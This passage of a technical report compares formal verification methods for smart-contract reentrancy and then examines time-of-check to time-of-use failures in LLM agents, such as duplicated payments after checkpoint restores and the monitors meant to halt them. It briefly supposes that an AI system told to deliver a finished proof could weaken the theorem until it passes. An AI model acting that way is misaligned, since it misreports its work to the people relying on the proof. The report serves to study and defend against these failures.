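If the auction takes bids in a token instead of ether, whether it can pay its debts depends on a balance stored in the token's contract, which the auction does not control. Bräm and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. The token might have a function that lets strangers take the auction's tokens. Or, during a transfer, it might set the auction's balance to zero and call another contract before restoring it.

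To address the first danger, they attach a promise to the token's interface, the public list of its functions. Under this promise, only a call from a token's owner can lower that owner's balance. The promise applies to every function of the token, including those the interface does not list.

The second danger resembles read-only reentrancy. In the paper's example, the auction has a function that shares out surplus tokens among earlier bidders. If a bidder's code calls it while the balance reads zero, the calculated surplus is negative and everyone's refund shrinks. 2Vyper cannot prove that the auction can always cover its debts, but it can prove that the auction covers them whenever its lock is off. The surplus function then fails verification until the programmer makes it check the lock too.

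This would be useful for describing the Curve pools because the specification would define when a number is reliable. However, it requires proofs about every contract the invariant mentions, and each of those contracts has to meet its guarantees. A lender cannot impose those guarantees on a pool that is already running.

The inequality printed for the token auction is reversed. It requires the debts to be at least as large as the tokens held, so a bankrupt auction would satisfy it. This is surely a misprint, because the surrounding argument works only with the inequality the other way round, but Hirai made the same mistake in 2016.

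### Ownership as a built-in specification

The DAO had no specification. Bräm and colleagues reduce that problem by building some expectations into their tool. A resource, such as a token, has an owner. Nobody can duplicate it, and nobody can take it without the owner's consent.

The programmer declares the resource and states how it corresponds to the contract's data, for instance that each person's holding equals their entry in `balances`. During verification only, 2Vyper keeps its own record of who owns what. Whenever the code changes `balances`, the programmer must add a matching command such as "transfer 10 from A to B". The verifier accepts that command only if A has 10 and A made the call. A function that lets strangers steal tokens therefore fails verification, even if the programmer never thought about theft.

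A contract can also hold money that belongs to someone else, as when the auction keeps ether that a bidder still has a claim to. 2Vyper can represent such claims as a second resource, and then lets the contract send ether only to people with a large enough claim. When the researchers gave it the vulnerable part of The DAO, it reported an error by default, because the code did not ensure that ether went only to its rightful owners.

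The researchers also verified real contracts, some of which they first translated from Solidity into Vyper.

| Contract | Lines, including specification | Lines of specification | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, vulnerable part (rejected) | 17 | 2 | 5 |
| ERC-20 token | 98 | 31 | 12 |
| ERC-1363 token | 142 | 31 | 23 |
| Token sale, largest of four contracts | 159 | 30 | 102 |
| Uniswap v1 | 398 | 115 | 113 |

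Some contracts also needed specifications for the interfaces they use, which came to 45 lines for Uniswap. These numbers are modest, but they don't measure how long it took to find the right conditions.

The Uniswap contract that Bräm and colleagues verified has a known reentrancy flaw. They describe proving which tokens and ether each function moves, but the attack broke a different property, the constant-product rule, so the proof can be valid despite the flaw. 2Vyper also works on source code, so it would not have detected that the Vyper compiler was producing faulty guards for Curve.

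### Types that track trust

Writing such conditions takes skill. *Compositional Security for Reentrant Applications* (Cecchetti, Yao and colleagues, 2021) presents an approach that doesn't need them, a small programming language called SeRIF that rejects code in which a callback could do harm. SeRIF builds on information flow control, in which programmers label data and code by how much they trust it, and a type checker stops untrusted data from influencing trusted data.

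A public contract has to break that rule, because strangers call functions that change its records. Programmers mark such functions as endorsing the caller, so the call may act with more trust than its source deserves. Reentrancy is then recognisable as trusted code calling untrusted code, which uses an endorsing function to re-enter trusted code before the first call has finished.

This definition depends on trust rather than contract boundaries. Cecchetti and colleagues tested it on a version of The DAO split across several contracts that update one another. An attacker can leave one contract and enter another before the update. Abraham and colleagues' definition misses this because it looks for calls back into the same contract. GMX lost money in a similar way in 2025. The trust-based definition would also cover a pool and a lender if both carried the same label.

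SeRIF's main rule is that while an endorsing function is running, no other call may gain the same trust. The exception is when the function's last step is an external call. No trusted work remains after that call, so a callback has the same effect as a separate call made later. This is also why checks-effects-interactions works. If the external call comes earlier, the programmer needs either a runtime lock or a guarantee that the called code won't let untrusted code back in.

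Uniswap's exchange function makes two token transfers, so the first cannot be the function's last step. The type checker rejects the function until the programmer adds a lock or writes the promise into the token's interface. Runtime Verification's 2018 proof assumed the same promise, but nothing enforced it. With labels, a token that called untrusted code without a lock would fail the type check. But the checker rightly ignores promises from code the programmer does not trust. Uniswap accepted any token from anyone, so it would have needed the lock.

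The group proved that if a program passes, any property of trusted data that holds without reentrancy also holds with it, whatever the attacker's code does. The programmer does not have to state the property. The theorem does not show that the property holds without reentrancy.

Cecchetti and colleagues ran the type checker on 11 versions of four programs, each 35 to 133 lines long, and it correctly separated the five vulnerable versions from the six safe ones. Each check took between 2 and 6.5 seconds on a desktop computer from 2015. One of the programs was Town Crier, a service that delivers outside data to contracts. Town Crier lets a customer's code respond to a delivery by cancelling other requests. The type checker accepts this callback, which customers need, whereas a lock on the whole contract would forbid it. About 13% of Town Crier's lines needed labels, and the shorter programs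 needed proportionally more. These programs are short condensations of known problems, so they are weak evidence of how much effort a large project would take.

### Checks-effects-interactions as a theorem

In *Using Coq to Enforce the Checks-Effects-Interactions Pattern in DeepSEA Smart Contracts*, Britten, Sjöberg and Reeves (2021) turned the familiar programming advice into a property to prove. DeepSEA is a language for writing contracts that can be studied in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

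Their rule checks a function line by line and tracks whether outside code could have run yet. The function may write to storage until it makes an external call. It may make only one such call, and it may not write to storage afterward. The rule forbids one of their examples, which sends 42 units and then sets a variable called `transferSuccessful`, but would allow it if the function set the variable before sending the money. A loop must not change whether outside code could have run, so a function cannot make payments inside a loop.

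Coq finds the proof automatically for most functions that follow the pattern. Other proofs can then use the result to treat the payment as a plain movement of ether, since a function makes at most one payment and changes nothing afterwards.

Britten and colleagues acknowledge that this last step is informal, because they did not prove that the simple model reaches the same states as one with full reentrancy. They also acknowledge that the rule rejects some safe code, because it does not account for locks or for "if" statements that exclude each other. Many detectors have the same problem with locks, but a function that passes this check comes with a proof that it follows the pattern.

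*Foundational Verification of Smart Contracts through Verified Compilation* (2024) reports that DeepSEA had a compiler with its own correctness proof and that its developers had verified a market maker similar to Uniswap. A proved compiler addresses the kind of compiler fault that undermined Curve's reentrancy guards. But the proof covers only individual function calls, and users still have to supply their own model of the surrounding blockchain.

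### What each method accepts and costs

All four methods accept a contract that updates its records before it pays. They differ on contracts that pay first and on how much the programmer has to write.

| Method | Pays first, with every function locked | What the programmer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Callback-free proof | Accepts | Nothing for this property; invariants need a separate proof |
| 2Vyper | Accepts, given a condition about the lock | Conditions and resource commands, often a fifth to a third of the lines |
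| Trust labels | Accepts | Labels, and code written in the new language |
| DeepSEA rule | Rejects | Code written in DeepSEA; the proof is usually automatic |

The callback-free proof looks like the best first step for a developer who has an existing contract but no specification. 2Vyper requires more from the developer, but it can check properties that the other methods don't address, such as who is allowed to take whose money.

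Bräm and colleagues also argue that methods requiring contracts to be effectively callback-free exclude a growing number of contracts that use callbacks on purpose. Their example is ERC-1363, a token standard that lets users do in one transaction what takes several with ERC-20. They report that the contract is not effectively callback-free, but they verified it with 2Vyper.

The relaxed version by Albert and colleagues partly answers this objection. It accepts such a contract if the programmer can rank the outcomes and the code preserves the ranking. They also argue that few programmers need this, because most prefer to forbid any unusual behaviour that callbacks introduce. Ethereum's early history partly supports both sides. Callbacks did become more common, rising from about 0.16% of executions before April 2017 to about 1% in the following three months. But only six of the 155,662 executions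 with callbacks in those three months failed the callback-free check.

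## Invariants checked at every outgoing call, 2022 to 2026

Hirai's 2016 proof required the Deed contract's invariant to hold whenever the contract lost control, and assumed it held when control came back. Only a specialist could have written that proof, which used a theorem prover that few developers knew. From 2022 the same rule appeared in more accessible tools, first in a general-purpose programming language and then as an option in a commercial verifier.

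### Callbacks as ordinary function calls

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Programmers write conditions next to the code, and an automated prover checks them. In *Deductive Verification of Smart Contracts with Dafny*, Cassez, Fuller and Antón Quiles (2022) wrote whole contracts in Dafny and found that they could handle callbacks without extending the language.

The example is a token contract with two functions. `mint` creates tokens and `transfer` moves them. The invariant is that the customers' balances add up to the number of tokens minted. After a transfer, the contract notifies the recipient by running the recipient's code.

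In the model, a method called `externalCall` stands for anything the recipient might do. It can call `transfer` or `mint` with arbitrary arguments, or call neither, and may then start again. The prover has to check every choice. Because `transfer` makes an external call of its own, callbacks can nest to any depth.

These methods call one another recursively, so the proof must show that the calls end. Every call uses at least one unit of gas, so less remains at each level of nesting, and the proof in Dafny can use induction on the remaining gas. Hirai had not carried out the corresponding induction in Isabelle.

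`externalCall` requires the invariant to hold when it starts. Suppose 100 tokens exist and someone transfers 10. The correct function credits the recipient, debits the sender and then notifies the recipient. If the notification comes before the debit, the balances add up to 110 when the recipient's code starts. When Cassez and colleagues swapped the debit and the notification, Dafny could no longer verify the function.

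They acknowledge having no formal proof that `externalCall` captures every possible reentrant call, but they show that it can produce several kinds, such as any number of calls to `mint` in a row. They wrote the method by hand, with a branch for each of the token's two functions, and were still working on generating such models automatically.

A larger gap lies between the Dafny program and the contract that people use. No compiler from Dafny to Ethereum bytecode existed, so a developer would have to rewrite the verified program in Solidity. The researchers call that translation straightforward, but the proof would not cover a mistake in it. Verifying the contracts they tried, including a simplified auction, took seconds on a laptop.

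### Weak and strong invariants in Certora's prover

Certora's prover takes the Solidity contract as it is, and the developer writes the specification in a separate language. Certora's *Invariants* describes how the prover handles weak and strong invariants. For a weak invariant, the prover uses the induction over function calls described in the first section.

For a strong invariant, it does the same and adds further steps at each unresolved call, which is a call that may run code the prover cannot identify:

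1. Before the call, it asserts the invariant, and reports a violation if the invariant is false.
2. After the call, it assumes the invariant.
3. If the call is a delegated call, which runs outside code as the contract's own, it then gives the contract's storage arbitrary values and asserts the invariant again.

The last step is very hard to pass, since few useful conditions on stored data survive arbitrary values.

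Certora added the keywords `weak` and `strong` for invariants in version 7.10.1 of its prover, on 25 July 2024, according to its *Prover Release Notes* (2024). The prover treats an invariant with neither keyword as weak, so developers have to request the stronger check.

In the faulty withdrawal from the first section, a contract holding 100 units pays 10 before clearing the customer's record. This example shows what each kind can detect.

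| Moment in a withdrawal without callbacks | Holdings | Owed | Do holdings cover what is owed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the payment | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| The customer's code starts | 90 | 100 | No |
| The withdrawal ends | 90 | 90 | Yes |

A weak invariant misses the bug under the prover's default settings. Certora's *The Methods Block* explains that, by default, the prover lets an unknown call change other contracts in any way but assumes that the call does not change the caller's stored data or take any ether from the caller beyond the payment itself. This setting is called `HAVOC_ECF`, after the effectively callback-free property from the previous section. It suits contracts that have that property, but the faulty withdrawal lacks it. Under this assumption, the prover checks only the last row of the table, where the invariant is true.

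A stricter setting, `HAVOC_ALL`, lets the call change everything, including the caller's records. The weak invariant then fails for the faulty withdrawal, but also for the corrected one, because the prover cannot determine on its own which changes outside code could really make. Certora describes the setting as sound but often too restrictive.

Checking a strong invariant should reveal the bug, but only if the prover deducts the payment before the check. Certora describes a strong invariant as one that holds whenever the contract yields control to an external function. That moment is the second row, where the prover would find a mismatch, 90 against 100. But the listed steps place the assertion before the call, and Certora's description doesn't specify whether the prover has deducted the 10 units by then. If it hasn't, the prover checks the values in the first row and the invariant passes.

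In that case, assuming the invariant after the call would hide the bug. The prover would discard every run in which the contract holds 90 and owes 100, keep only runs in which somebody has sent at least 10 units back, and then prove the faulty withdrawal correct. A developer can find out which check the prover makes by trying it on a withdrawal known to be faulty. The Dafny token avoids this problem because its notification transfers no money.

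The corrected withdrawal passes whether the check runs just before the payment or when the customer's code starts. The contract holds 100 and owes 90 at the first point, and holds 90 and owes 90 at the second.

If the prover deducts the payment from the contract's balance, it will also flag a contract that pays before updating its records, even if every function has a lock. The developer may dismiss the report as a false alarm, but a lender could still read the shortfall. Certora recommends strong invariants especially for contracts without global locks.

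### Telling the prover what outside code can do

Developers can also replace the unknown code with something more specific. With `DISPATCHER(true)`, the prover assumes that the called contract is one the developer has supplied. Certora says this is the most common form of the `DISPATCHER` option, and that developers often use the option for ERC-20 tokens. If they supply only ordinary tokens, the proof assumes a well-behaved token, as the Uniswap v1 proof did in 2018. Certora's *Unresolved Call Harness* describes a newer feature that redirects unknown calls to a contract the developer writes. This reduces false alarms, but the result depends on how well that contract represents real outside code.

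Certora's training exercise *Flashloan exploit* shows why it can be worth modelling the code that a contract calls. A token contract lends out ether, runs the borrower's code, and then checks that its balance is at least what it was before the loan. The invariant is that its ether covers the total supply of tokens. Suppose the contract holds 100 ether and has issued 100 tokens, and a borrower takes 50 ether and deposits it back as a customer. The balance is 100 again, so the loan counts as repaid, but the borrower has received 50 new tokens. The contract has now issued 150 tokens against 100 ether, which breaks the invariant.

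This invariant is weak, but it exposes the fault because the model includes a borrower who calls back. The 100-unit contract would fail the same way if the model included a customer who withdraws twice, since it would end with 80 units while owing 90.

Each time the tutorial's borrower contract runs, it takes two steps, and each step is a deposit, a loan, a vote or nothing, although the tutorial introduces it as a contract that "may do anything". Those steps are enough to find this fault, but a proof that relied on the same borrower would not cover longer sequences or other functions.

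### A rule for read-only reentrancy

Certora added a built-in rule for read-only reentrancy, `viewReentrancy`, on 15 July 2023, nine months after ChainSecurity published the Curve problem. A developer can switch it on without writing a specification. Certora's *Built-in Rules* defines the check using view functions, which return information without changing anything. Whenever a function makes an external call, the contract's view functions must either all return what they would have returned when that function started or all return what they will return when it ends.

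Suppose the 100-unit contract has view functions for its holdings and its debts. They return 100 and 100 before the faulty withdrawal and 90 and 90 after it. While the customer's code runs, they return 90 and 100, which matches neither state, so the rule should report the withdrawal function. If the withdrawal function clears the record before calling the customer's code, the view functions already return 90 and 90 during the call, and the withdrawal function passes.

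The rule needs no information about the lender, which makes it much easier to use than an invariant that spans two contracts, but it also rejects some harmless code. For example, a function that pays two customers in turn might clear each customer's record just before paying them. During the first payment, one record is zero and the other is not. The rule rejects this code because that state matches neither the start nor the end of the function, even though the contract can cover its debts throughout.

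### Solidity's own checker

In 2016, the verifier in Solidity's compiler could not handle contracts that called other contracts. Since about 2020, its successor, the SMTChecker, has treated every external call as a call to hostile code, even when the other contract's source is available, because a different contract may be at that address. The programmer writes conditions as `assert` statements, and the checker tries to prove that they always hold.

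Solidity's *SMTChecker and Formal Verification* gives the example of a contract with a number x and a lock. One function turns on the lock, calls unknown code, and then asserts that x has not changed. Another function sets x, but only when the lock is off. The solver works out by itself that

lock ⇒ x = x′,

where x′ is the value of x after the call. In other words, if the lock is on, no callback can change x. Certora's prover would need the developer to supply a fact of this kind.

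If the function that sets x ignores the lock, the checker reports the callback that breaks the assertion. Ethereum's *SMTChecker and Synthesis of External Functions* (2021) includes a harder case, in which the assertion fails only if outside code calls one function three times and another once, and the checker found that sequence too. Searching for an attacker's program is practical, at least for these very small contracts, although Erins had thought in 2019 that it would take far more computation than verifying Uniswap without one.

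The same post tests a simplified ERC-777 token with the assertion that a transfer leaves the total supply unchanged. The checker found a counterexample in which a customer deposits 974 units, starts a transfer of 1, and deposits 1 more when the token calls back, raising the supply to 975. Nobody has lost anything, so the fault is arguably in the assertion. Ethereum suggests adding a lock if the developer wants the supply to stay fixed during a transfer.

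Solidity's manual describes the absence of a warning as "an undisputed mathematical proof of correctness", provided that the checker and its solver have no bugs. The tradeoff is that the checker raises false alarms and leaves some checks undecided, especially for large contracts. GitHub's *SMTChecker* (2024) records a complaint that the tool could not determine what a function called through Solidity's low-level `call` would change. The reply was that the checker deliberately overestimates what such a call can do to stay sound.

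### How a false invariant can pass

Certora warns users of several ways its prover can accept an invariant that a contract violates, even when the underlying solver works correctly.

The developer can tell the prover to skip a function, usually to save time. In one of Certora's examples, the invariant is that an account's balance is zero, and a filter excludes the deposit function. If only deposits can raise a balance, the invariant will pass, although the first deposit breaks it. Nobody has run the verifier on the code that fails, which is the first of the four ways to miss a bug given at the start of this report.

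An added assumption can have much the same effect. Suppose P(n) means that the invariant holds after n calls. If the developer adds an assumption Q, the prover shows only that

P(n) ∧ Q ⇒ P(n + 1).

Some assumptions are harmless, such as that nobody sends a transaction from the zero address, but others can hide a bug. For example, a developer might try to prove the invariant that a contract's holdings of an asset cover its internal accounts, while assuming that nobody uses the contract's function for withdrawing excess tokens on that asset. If the code doesn't enforce this assumption, the proof leaves out the withdrawal most likely to make the contract insolvent. It is safe to assume a second invariant if the prover has verified that one too.

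A false invariant can also pass because evaluating it causes an error. Certora describes a contract that stores a list of numbers, with the false invariant that every number is zero. Suppose someone adds a 2 to an empty list. Reading the first number before the addition fails, so the prover cannot assume that the invariant held at that point, and it discards the whole run, including the violation. The tool is unsound in this case, and a developer who hasn't read Certora's warning would have little reason to suspect it.

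The remaining danger is that a function in another contract breaks the invariant. In Certora's example, the `SupplyTracker` contract keeps a copy of a token's total supply, and the invariant is that the copy matches the original. A function of the token might change the supply without updating the tracker. Certora warns that the prover will miss this because it checks only the main contract's functions, but elsewhere on the same page it says that the prover by default checks the functions of every contract the developer has loaded. The warning may therefore be out of date for a token that has been loaded, but it still applies to contracts that haven't been.

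Strong invariants have the same weakness when a contract pays in tokens. Suppose the 100-unit contract holds its money in an ERC-777 token whose code the prover does not have. Just before it requests the transfer, the contract holds 100 units and owes 100. The token then moves 10 units and calls the customer while the contract still owes 100. This shortfall arises inside the token's code, after the prover's last check.

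### Uniswap v4 and its hooks

The first two Uniswap proofs assumed tokens were well behaved, and the second left out the case in which a trade calls the trader's code. Version 4 of Uniswap made outside code part of the design. A pool's creator can attach a hook, a contract that the exchange calls during trades and can change how much the trader pays or receives. A central contract, the Pool Manager, keeps the accounts for all pools.

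Perry's *Securing Uniswap v4* explains one of the rules that Certora proved about the protocol. The prover runs the same trade twice from the same starting state and lets the hook return any values, which may differ between runs. It then checks that the combined balance changes of the trader and the hook are the same in both runs. Since one possible hook changes nothing, every hook's total must equal that of an ordinary trade. For example, if the trader would normally receive 50 tokens, a hook can take 5 and leave the trader 45, but it cannot take 5 while the trader still gets 50.

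This property is a good choice because it specifies what a hook must never achieve without describing any particular hook. Perry concludes that it holds "regardless of the hook's implementation". But the model Perry describes varies only what the hook returns. Perry does not mention hooks that call the Pool Manager again before returning, and if the model left these out, the proof would not cover reentrancy through a hook.

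Perry also admits that the rule does not protect other users' balances. A second rule covers those by requiring that a trade change only the balances of the caller and the hook, and only for the pool's two tokens. Perry thinks that even with both rules, readers need to know which assumptions a proof depends on.

Certora (2025) made much broader claims in a promotional article that January. It said that its work with Uniswap had proved "entire classes of exploits impossible" and that hooks could not drain other pools. According to the article, intensive random testing had missed a problem in the router, which handles users' trades, but formal verification found it immediately.

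Perry gives a more modest account of what appears to be the same discovery. Uniswap's developers had a test that compared the amount a trader received with the amount specified. Certora's prover found that the test could fail if the router already had some ether, because the router would send that ether to the trader as well. Perry calls the case somewhat artificial and attributes it to an imprecise test, since the code had no bug. The example still shows an advantage of proof over random testing, because the prover checked starting states that the test's setup had ruled out.

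### Proofs about The DAO, Compound and Aave

Most research in this field uses small examples. Iskander (2026) argues in *Tridirectional Discriminating-Power Formal Verification of Smart Contract Reentrancy Defense* that proofs about such toy models do not carry over to real contracts, which have complicated storage, inherited code and many interacting functions. Iskander, who works at the verification firm Verdict Security, published 13 theorems in June about reentrancy in well-known contracts. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepted all of them.

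| Contract | What the theorems establish in the model |
|---|---|
| The DAO | An attacker can re-enter and break the match between balances and deposits |
| Compound v2, withdrawal functions | The lock prevents reentrancy |
| Aave V3, flash loans | The function follows a safe order around the borrower's code |
| Aave V3, with one deliberate fault | Reentrancy is possible |

The deliberate fault is the best part of the design. A check that accepts every contract would also accept Aave's, so the proof should be shown to fail on a version that differs in one respect. Cassez and colleagues did something similar when they swapped two lines of their token's code. Iskander tested only one such variant, made by hand.

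The proofs are about a Lean model of the source code, though Iskander repeatedly describes them as being about the "production-deployed" code itself. No tool derived the model from the Solidity source. Iskander lists the model's accuracy as an assumption, along with the correctness of the Solidity compiler. The complaint about toy models therefore applies to this work too, though less strongly.

Some of the paper's descriptions show why that assumption matters. It describes The DAO's split function as a simple payment made before the balance update, although the real function lost the money in a separate transfer. It also classes Aave's flash loan as following checks-effects-interactions, but by its own account the function checks the repayment after the borrower's code has run, which is not the textbook order. Neither point shows that a theorem is false, but anyone relying on these results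 has to compare the model with the contracts.

The last theorem combines the results for all the contracts, and Iskander presents it as evidence that the reasoning about locks carries over from one lending service to another. The earlier proofs were complete before work on this one began, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit. Mathematically, though, it only joins the earlier theorems with "and", as Iskander acknowledges, so it adds no new guarantee about any of the contracts.

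The work does not cover read-only reentrancy, and its Compound result concerns only the withdrawal functions. The function Rari left unlocked, `exitMarket`, was not a withdrawal function, so a similar proof about Rari's withdrawals could have succeeded while the pool remained open to attack. The project rechecks its proofs after every change to its own files, but so far it only plans to recheck them when a lending service changes its contracts. Changes of that kind preceded the losses at both Rari and GMX.

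### AI-written proofs and the choice of property

Language models may make proofs like these much less work to write. Iskander cites three research systems, Baldur, LeanDojo and COPRA, in which a model proposes a proof or its next step and a proof assistant checks it. Users don't have to trust the model, because the proof assistant rejects invalid proofs. For the paper, Iskander used Claude, Grok and Gemini to draft text, look for weaknesses and review the method, and relied on Lean to check the theorems.

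Lean does not check whether a theorem is worth proving, so it would accept a correct proof of Hirai's reversed inequality from 2016, which allowed a contract to lose money. Iskander tried to reduce one version of this risk by finalizing each theorem's statement before starting its proof. Otherwise, someone struggling with a proof may weaken the statement until the proof works, and an AI system instructed to produce a finished proof could do the same.

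Perry says that finding the right properties is one of the biggest challenges in both formal verification and random testing, and that Certora was lucky that Uniswap's developers had already written many tests. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it is consistent with the history of bugs such as the one at GMX. Neither Perry nor Iskander measured how well language models choose properties.

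## Agents that call tools on shared state: where the likeness to contracts holds, 2025 to 2026

A time-of-check to time-of-use gap is the interval between checking a fact and acting on it. An agent that checks a calendar and then books a meeting has one, and so does the faulty withdrawal in the first section, which pays before it updates the customer's record. Four studies published between August 2025 and August 2026 tested agents that acted on old information or did the same thing twice. These failures resemble reentrancy, but none involves a callback.

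### Data that changes between two tool calls

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, began with AgentDojo, a set of 97 test tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office environments. They dropped the tasks about malicious instructions and those that need only one tool call, which left 66. They read the correct sequence of tool calls for each of these and found that in 56, an early call reads something that a later call assumes is unchanged.

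That count measures how common the pattern is, but not how often it causes harm. Almost any task in which an agent reads a message and acts on it could qualify, and the study doesn't describe anyone changing the data during a run.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent's main model.

| Defence | How it works | Result when used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the user's request to discourage checking first and acting later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
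| Monitoring | GPT-4o labels risky pairs of tools in advance, and a monitor halts the agent before it completes such a pair | Caught 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of those the agent planned itself |
| Tool fusing | A program runs both tools as one operation, with no model reasoning in between | The average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the Slack tasks |

With all three in place, the share of completed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to about five. The starting figure is puzzling because the researchers had found the flaw by hand in 55 of the 66 plans. The percentages may count only the flaws the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is about eight tasks, or 12% of 66. If so, both percentages leave out most of the flaws.

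The monitor has much the same weakness as the pattern-based detectors for contracts. It assesses a pair of tools by their descriptions, without taking into account the user's request or the agent's plan.

Tool fusing had the clearest effect, but it only shortens the gap. Lilienthal and Hong call the fused operation atomic, which normally means that nothing else can happen between its steps. But 0.07 seconds is long enough for another program to change a database row, and they don't describe a lock that would prevent this. The fused tool must also make any decision that the model would have made between the two calls. For "pay this bill if there is enough money", it would have to check that the balance covers the bill.

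### Web pages that change while the agent is planning

A browser agent looks at a page and then spends several seconds choosing an action, during which the page may change. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement can load late and cover the spot the agent was about to click.

They define the vulnerability by two conditions that must both hold:

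s₁ ≠ s₂ and Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂).

Here s₁ is the page when the agent looks at it, s₂ is the page when the agent acts, and Bind(a, s) is the button or value that action a refers to on page s. A change between s₁ and s₂ is harmless if a still refers to the same button or value.

The group tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites.

| What changes | Example | Agents that failed |
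|---|---|---|
| Layout | A pop-up covers the link the agent wants | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 after the agent decides to buy at up to $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Validity | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that coped with layout changes select a button through the page's code, whereas the others click at screen coordinates. Selecting through the code doesn't help when the button stays in place and the price next to it changes.

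The proposed defence monitors the page while the agent plans. If anything relevant has changed by the time the agent is about to act, the defence cancels the action and alerts the user. Jiang and colleagues added it to a sample agent from OpenAI that had failed all 14 cases, and the agent then failed none of them in ten runs of each. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per action. Instructing the agent to be careful about page updates had made no measurable difference.

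A cancelled action counts as a success by this measure, even if the agent never finishes the task. Jiang and colleagues also expect harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, to cause unnecessary interruptions.

About 0.13 seconds still pass between the last check and the action, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning. An attacker would find it hard to hit such a short interval without knowing when the agent will finish planning. But browsers have no general operation that checks a condition and acts on it in one step. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding one, so that an agent could submit a click with a condition and the browser would refuse the click if the condition was no longer true. Ethereum contracts can already do this, because nothing else runs between a test and the next step unless the function hands over control.

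### Actions repeated after a restart

Many agent frameworks, the software that runs a model and passes on its tool calls, save checkpoints so that an operator can return the agent to an earlier point after a crash. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that restoring a checkpoint restores the agent's memory but does not undo the agent's actions elsewhere. If an agent pays someone $500 and then crashes, it may return to a point before the payment and pay again. Banks commonly ignore a second request with the same reference number, but the restored agent makes up a new number, so the bank treats the request as a new payment.

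The payee can cause the crash deliberately if the agent contacts a service run by the payee after paying. Of the failures in the four studies, this one is the most like the attack on The DAO. In both cases, the recipient gets paid again because the payer's record doesn't show the first payment. The DAO had not yet updated its record, while here the framework has restored an old one.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on a simulated bank, using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Qwen3-32B as the model. The agent made a duplicate payment in all ten runs that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten that did not. They also tested single-use approvals. After a restore, the agent again held an approval it had already used. A service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it in both attempts, while a service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt.

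They then looked at reports from users and developers of 12 agent frameworks. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. The reports describe repeated emails, charges and code changes, though some seem to come from ordinary bugs unrelated to checkpoints.

Zheng and colleagues blame the model, because existing protections depend on a retry being identical to the original request, and a model writes a slightly different one. This only partly explains the payment experiment. The reference number was random, so an ordinary program that generated a new one after restarting would also have paid twice. The usual fix is to save the number before sending the request and reuse it when retrying.

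Their argument is stronger when the model rewords the request or changes its plan, because the framework can't tell from a saved number whether the new call is a second attempt at the old action or a different action. ACRFence, their proposed fix, would log every irreversible call and have a second model compare new calls with the log. If a call meant the same as an earlier one, the agent would get the recorded reply and the action would not be repeated. They have not built or tested ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the second model could make mistakes or be deceived.

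### Replies lost after the action succeeded

Even without a crash, an agent may repeat an action if a service carries out its request but the reply gets lost, because the agent may assume the request failed and try again. To prevent this, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put a small program between the agent and its tools. After an unclear reply, the program checks whether the intended result already exists, and retries only if it doesn't. It also labels each request with an idempotency key, which a service can use to recognise and ignore repeats.

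The researchers did 300 simulated runs with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, 25 for each combination of task, fault level and method. One task was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, a call had a 35% chance of timing out after the service had received it. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicated action.

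| Fault level | Customer task, plain retry | Customer task, check first | Invoice task, plain retry | Invoice task, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

The improvement is large, but the comparison favors the new method because the instructions for the plain version told the agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The experiment measures the effect of careless retrying, not how often a normally configured agent repeats an action. The paper also calls the reduction in duplicates significant in every setting, although its p-values for the customer task at low and medium fault levels (0.0502 and 0.0622) are above the usual threshold of 0.05.

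A smaller test suggests that most of the benefit comes from checking the result. An agent that checked but never retried finished about 80% of its tasks, compared with 72% for the full method and 58% for plain retrying. It also produced slightly fewer duplicates than the full method.

At the highest fault level, the full method completed the customer task in 100% of runs, but 20% of those runs duplicated an action. The success condition printed in the paper allows this because it covers the customer's status and activation time but not the number of welcome messages, although the task asked for exactly one. The property was too weak to express what people wanted, which the first section lists as the third way to miss a bug.

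The method also has its own time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Some services take a while to show a change, so the program may check too early, treat the action as failed, and repeat it. The idempotency key is meant to catch such repeats. Mansoor and colleagues calculate it from the agent, the type of action, the content of the request and a time slot. The key stays the same when the program itself repeats a call, but it changes if a restored agent words its request differently, which leaves the problem that Zheng and colleagues described.

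### Callbacks in the Model Context Protocol

In a true callback, a tool would make the agent act again before the tool call had returned. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, allowed this until July 2026. Under the protocol, a client runs the agent's model and servers provide the tools. A feature called sampling let a server request text from the client's model, so the server didn't need its own access to a model.

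The original Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification let model calls occur through sampling "nested inside other MCP server features", and recommended that a person always be able to refuse them. The November 2025 revision extended sampling to tool calls, so a server could also request that the client's model use tools (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

An agent could therefore call a tool, and the tool's server could start another run of the agent's model before replying. If the agent had not yet recorded the effects of its first action, the nested run might work from outdated records, as the callback does in the faulty withdrawal. Whether the nested run could do damage would depend on which tools and data the client gave it. None of the four studies tested this.

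Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), part of the specification released on 28 July, replaced this arrangement. A server that needs something now ends the call with a reply listing what it needs. The client collects the answers and resends the original request with them attached. A server can still request a model run this way, which the protocol calls sampling, but Model Context Protocol (2026) has deprecated sampling and advises against using it in new software. Sampling will keep working for at least twelve months. The redesign was mainly intended to let any copy of a server handle any request, which makes large services easier to run.

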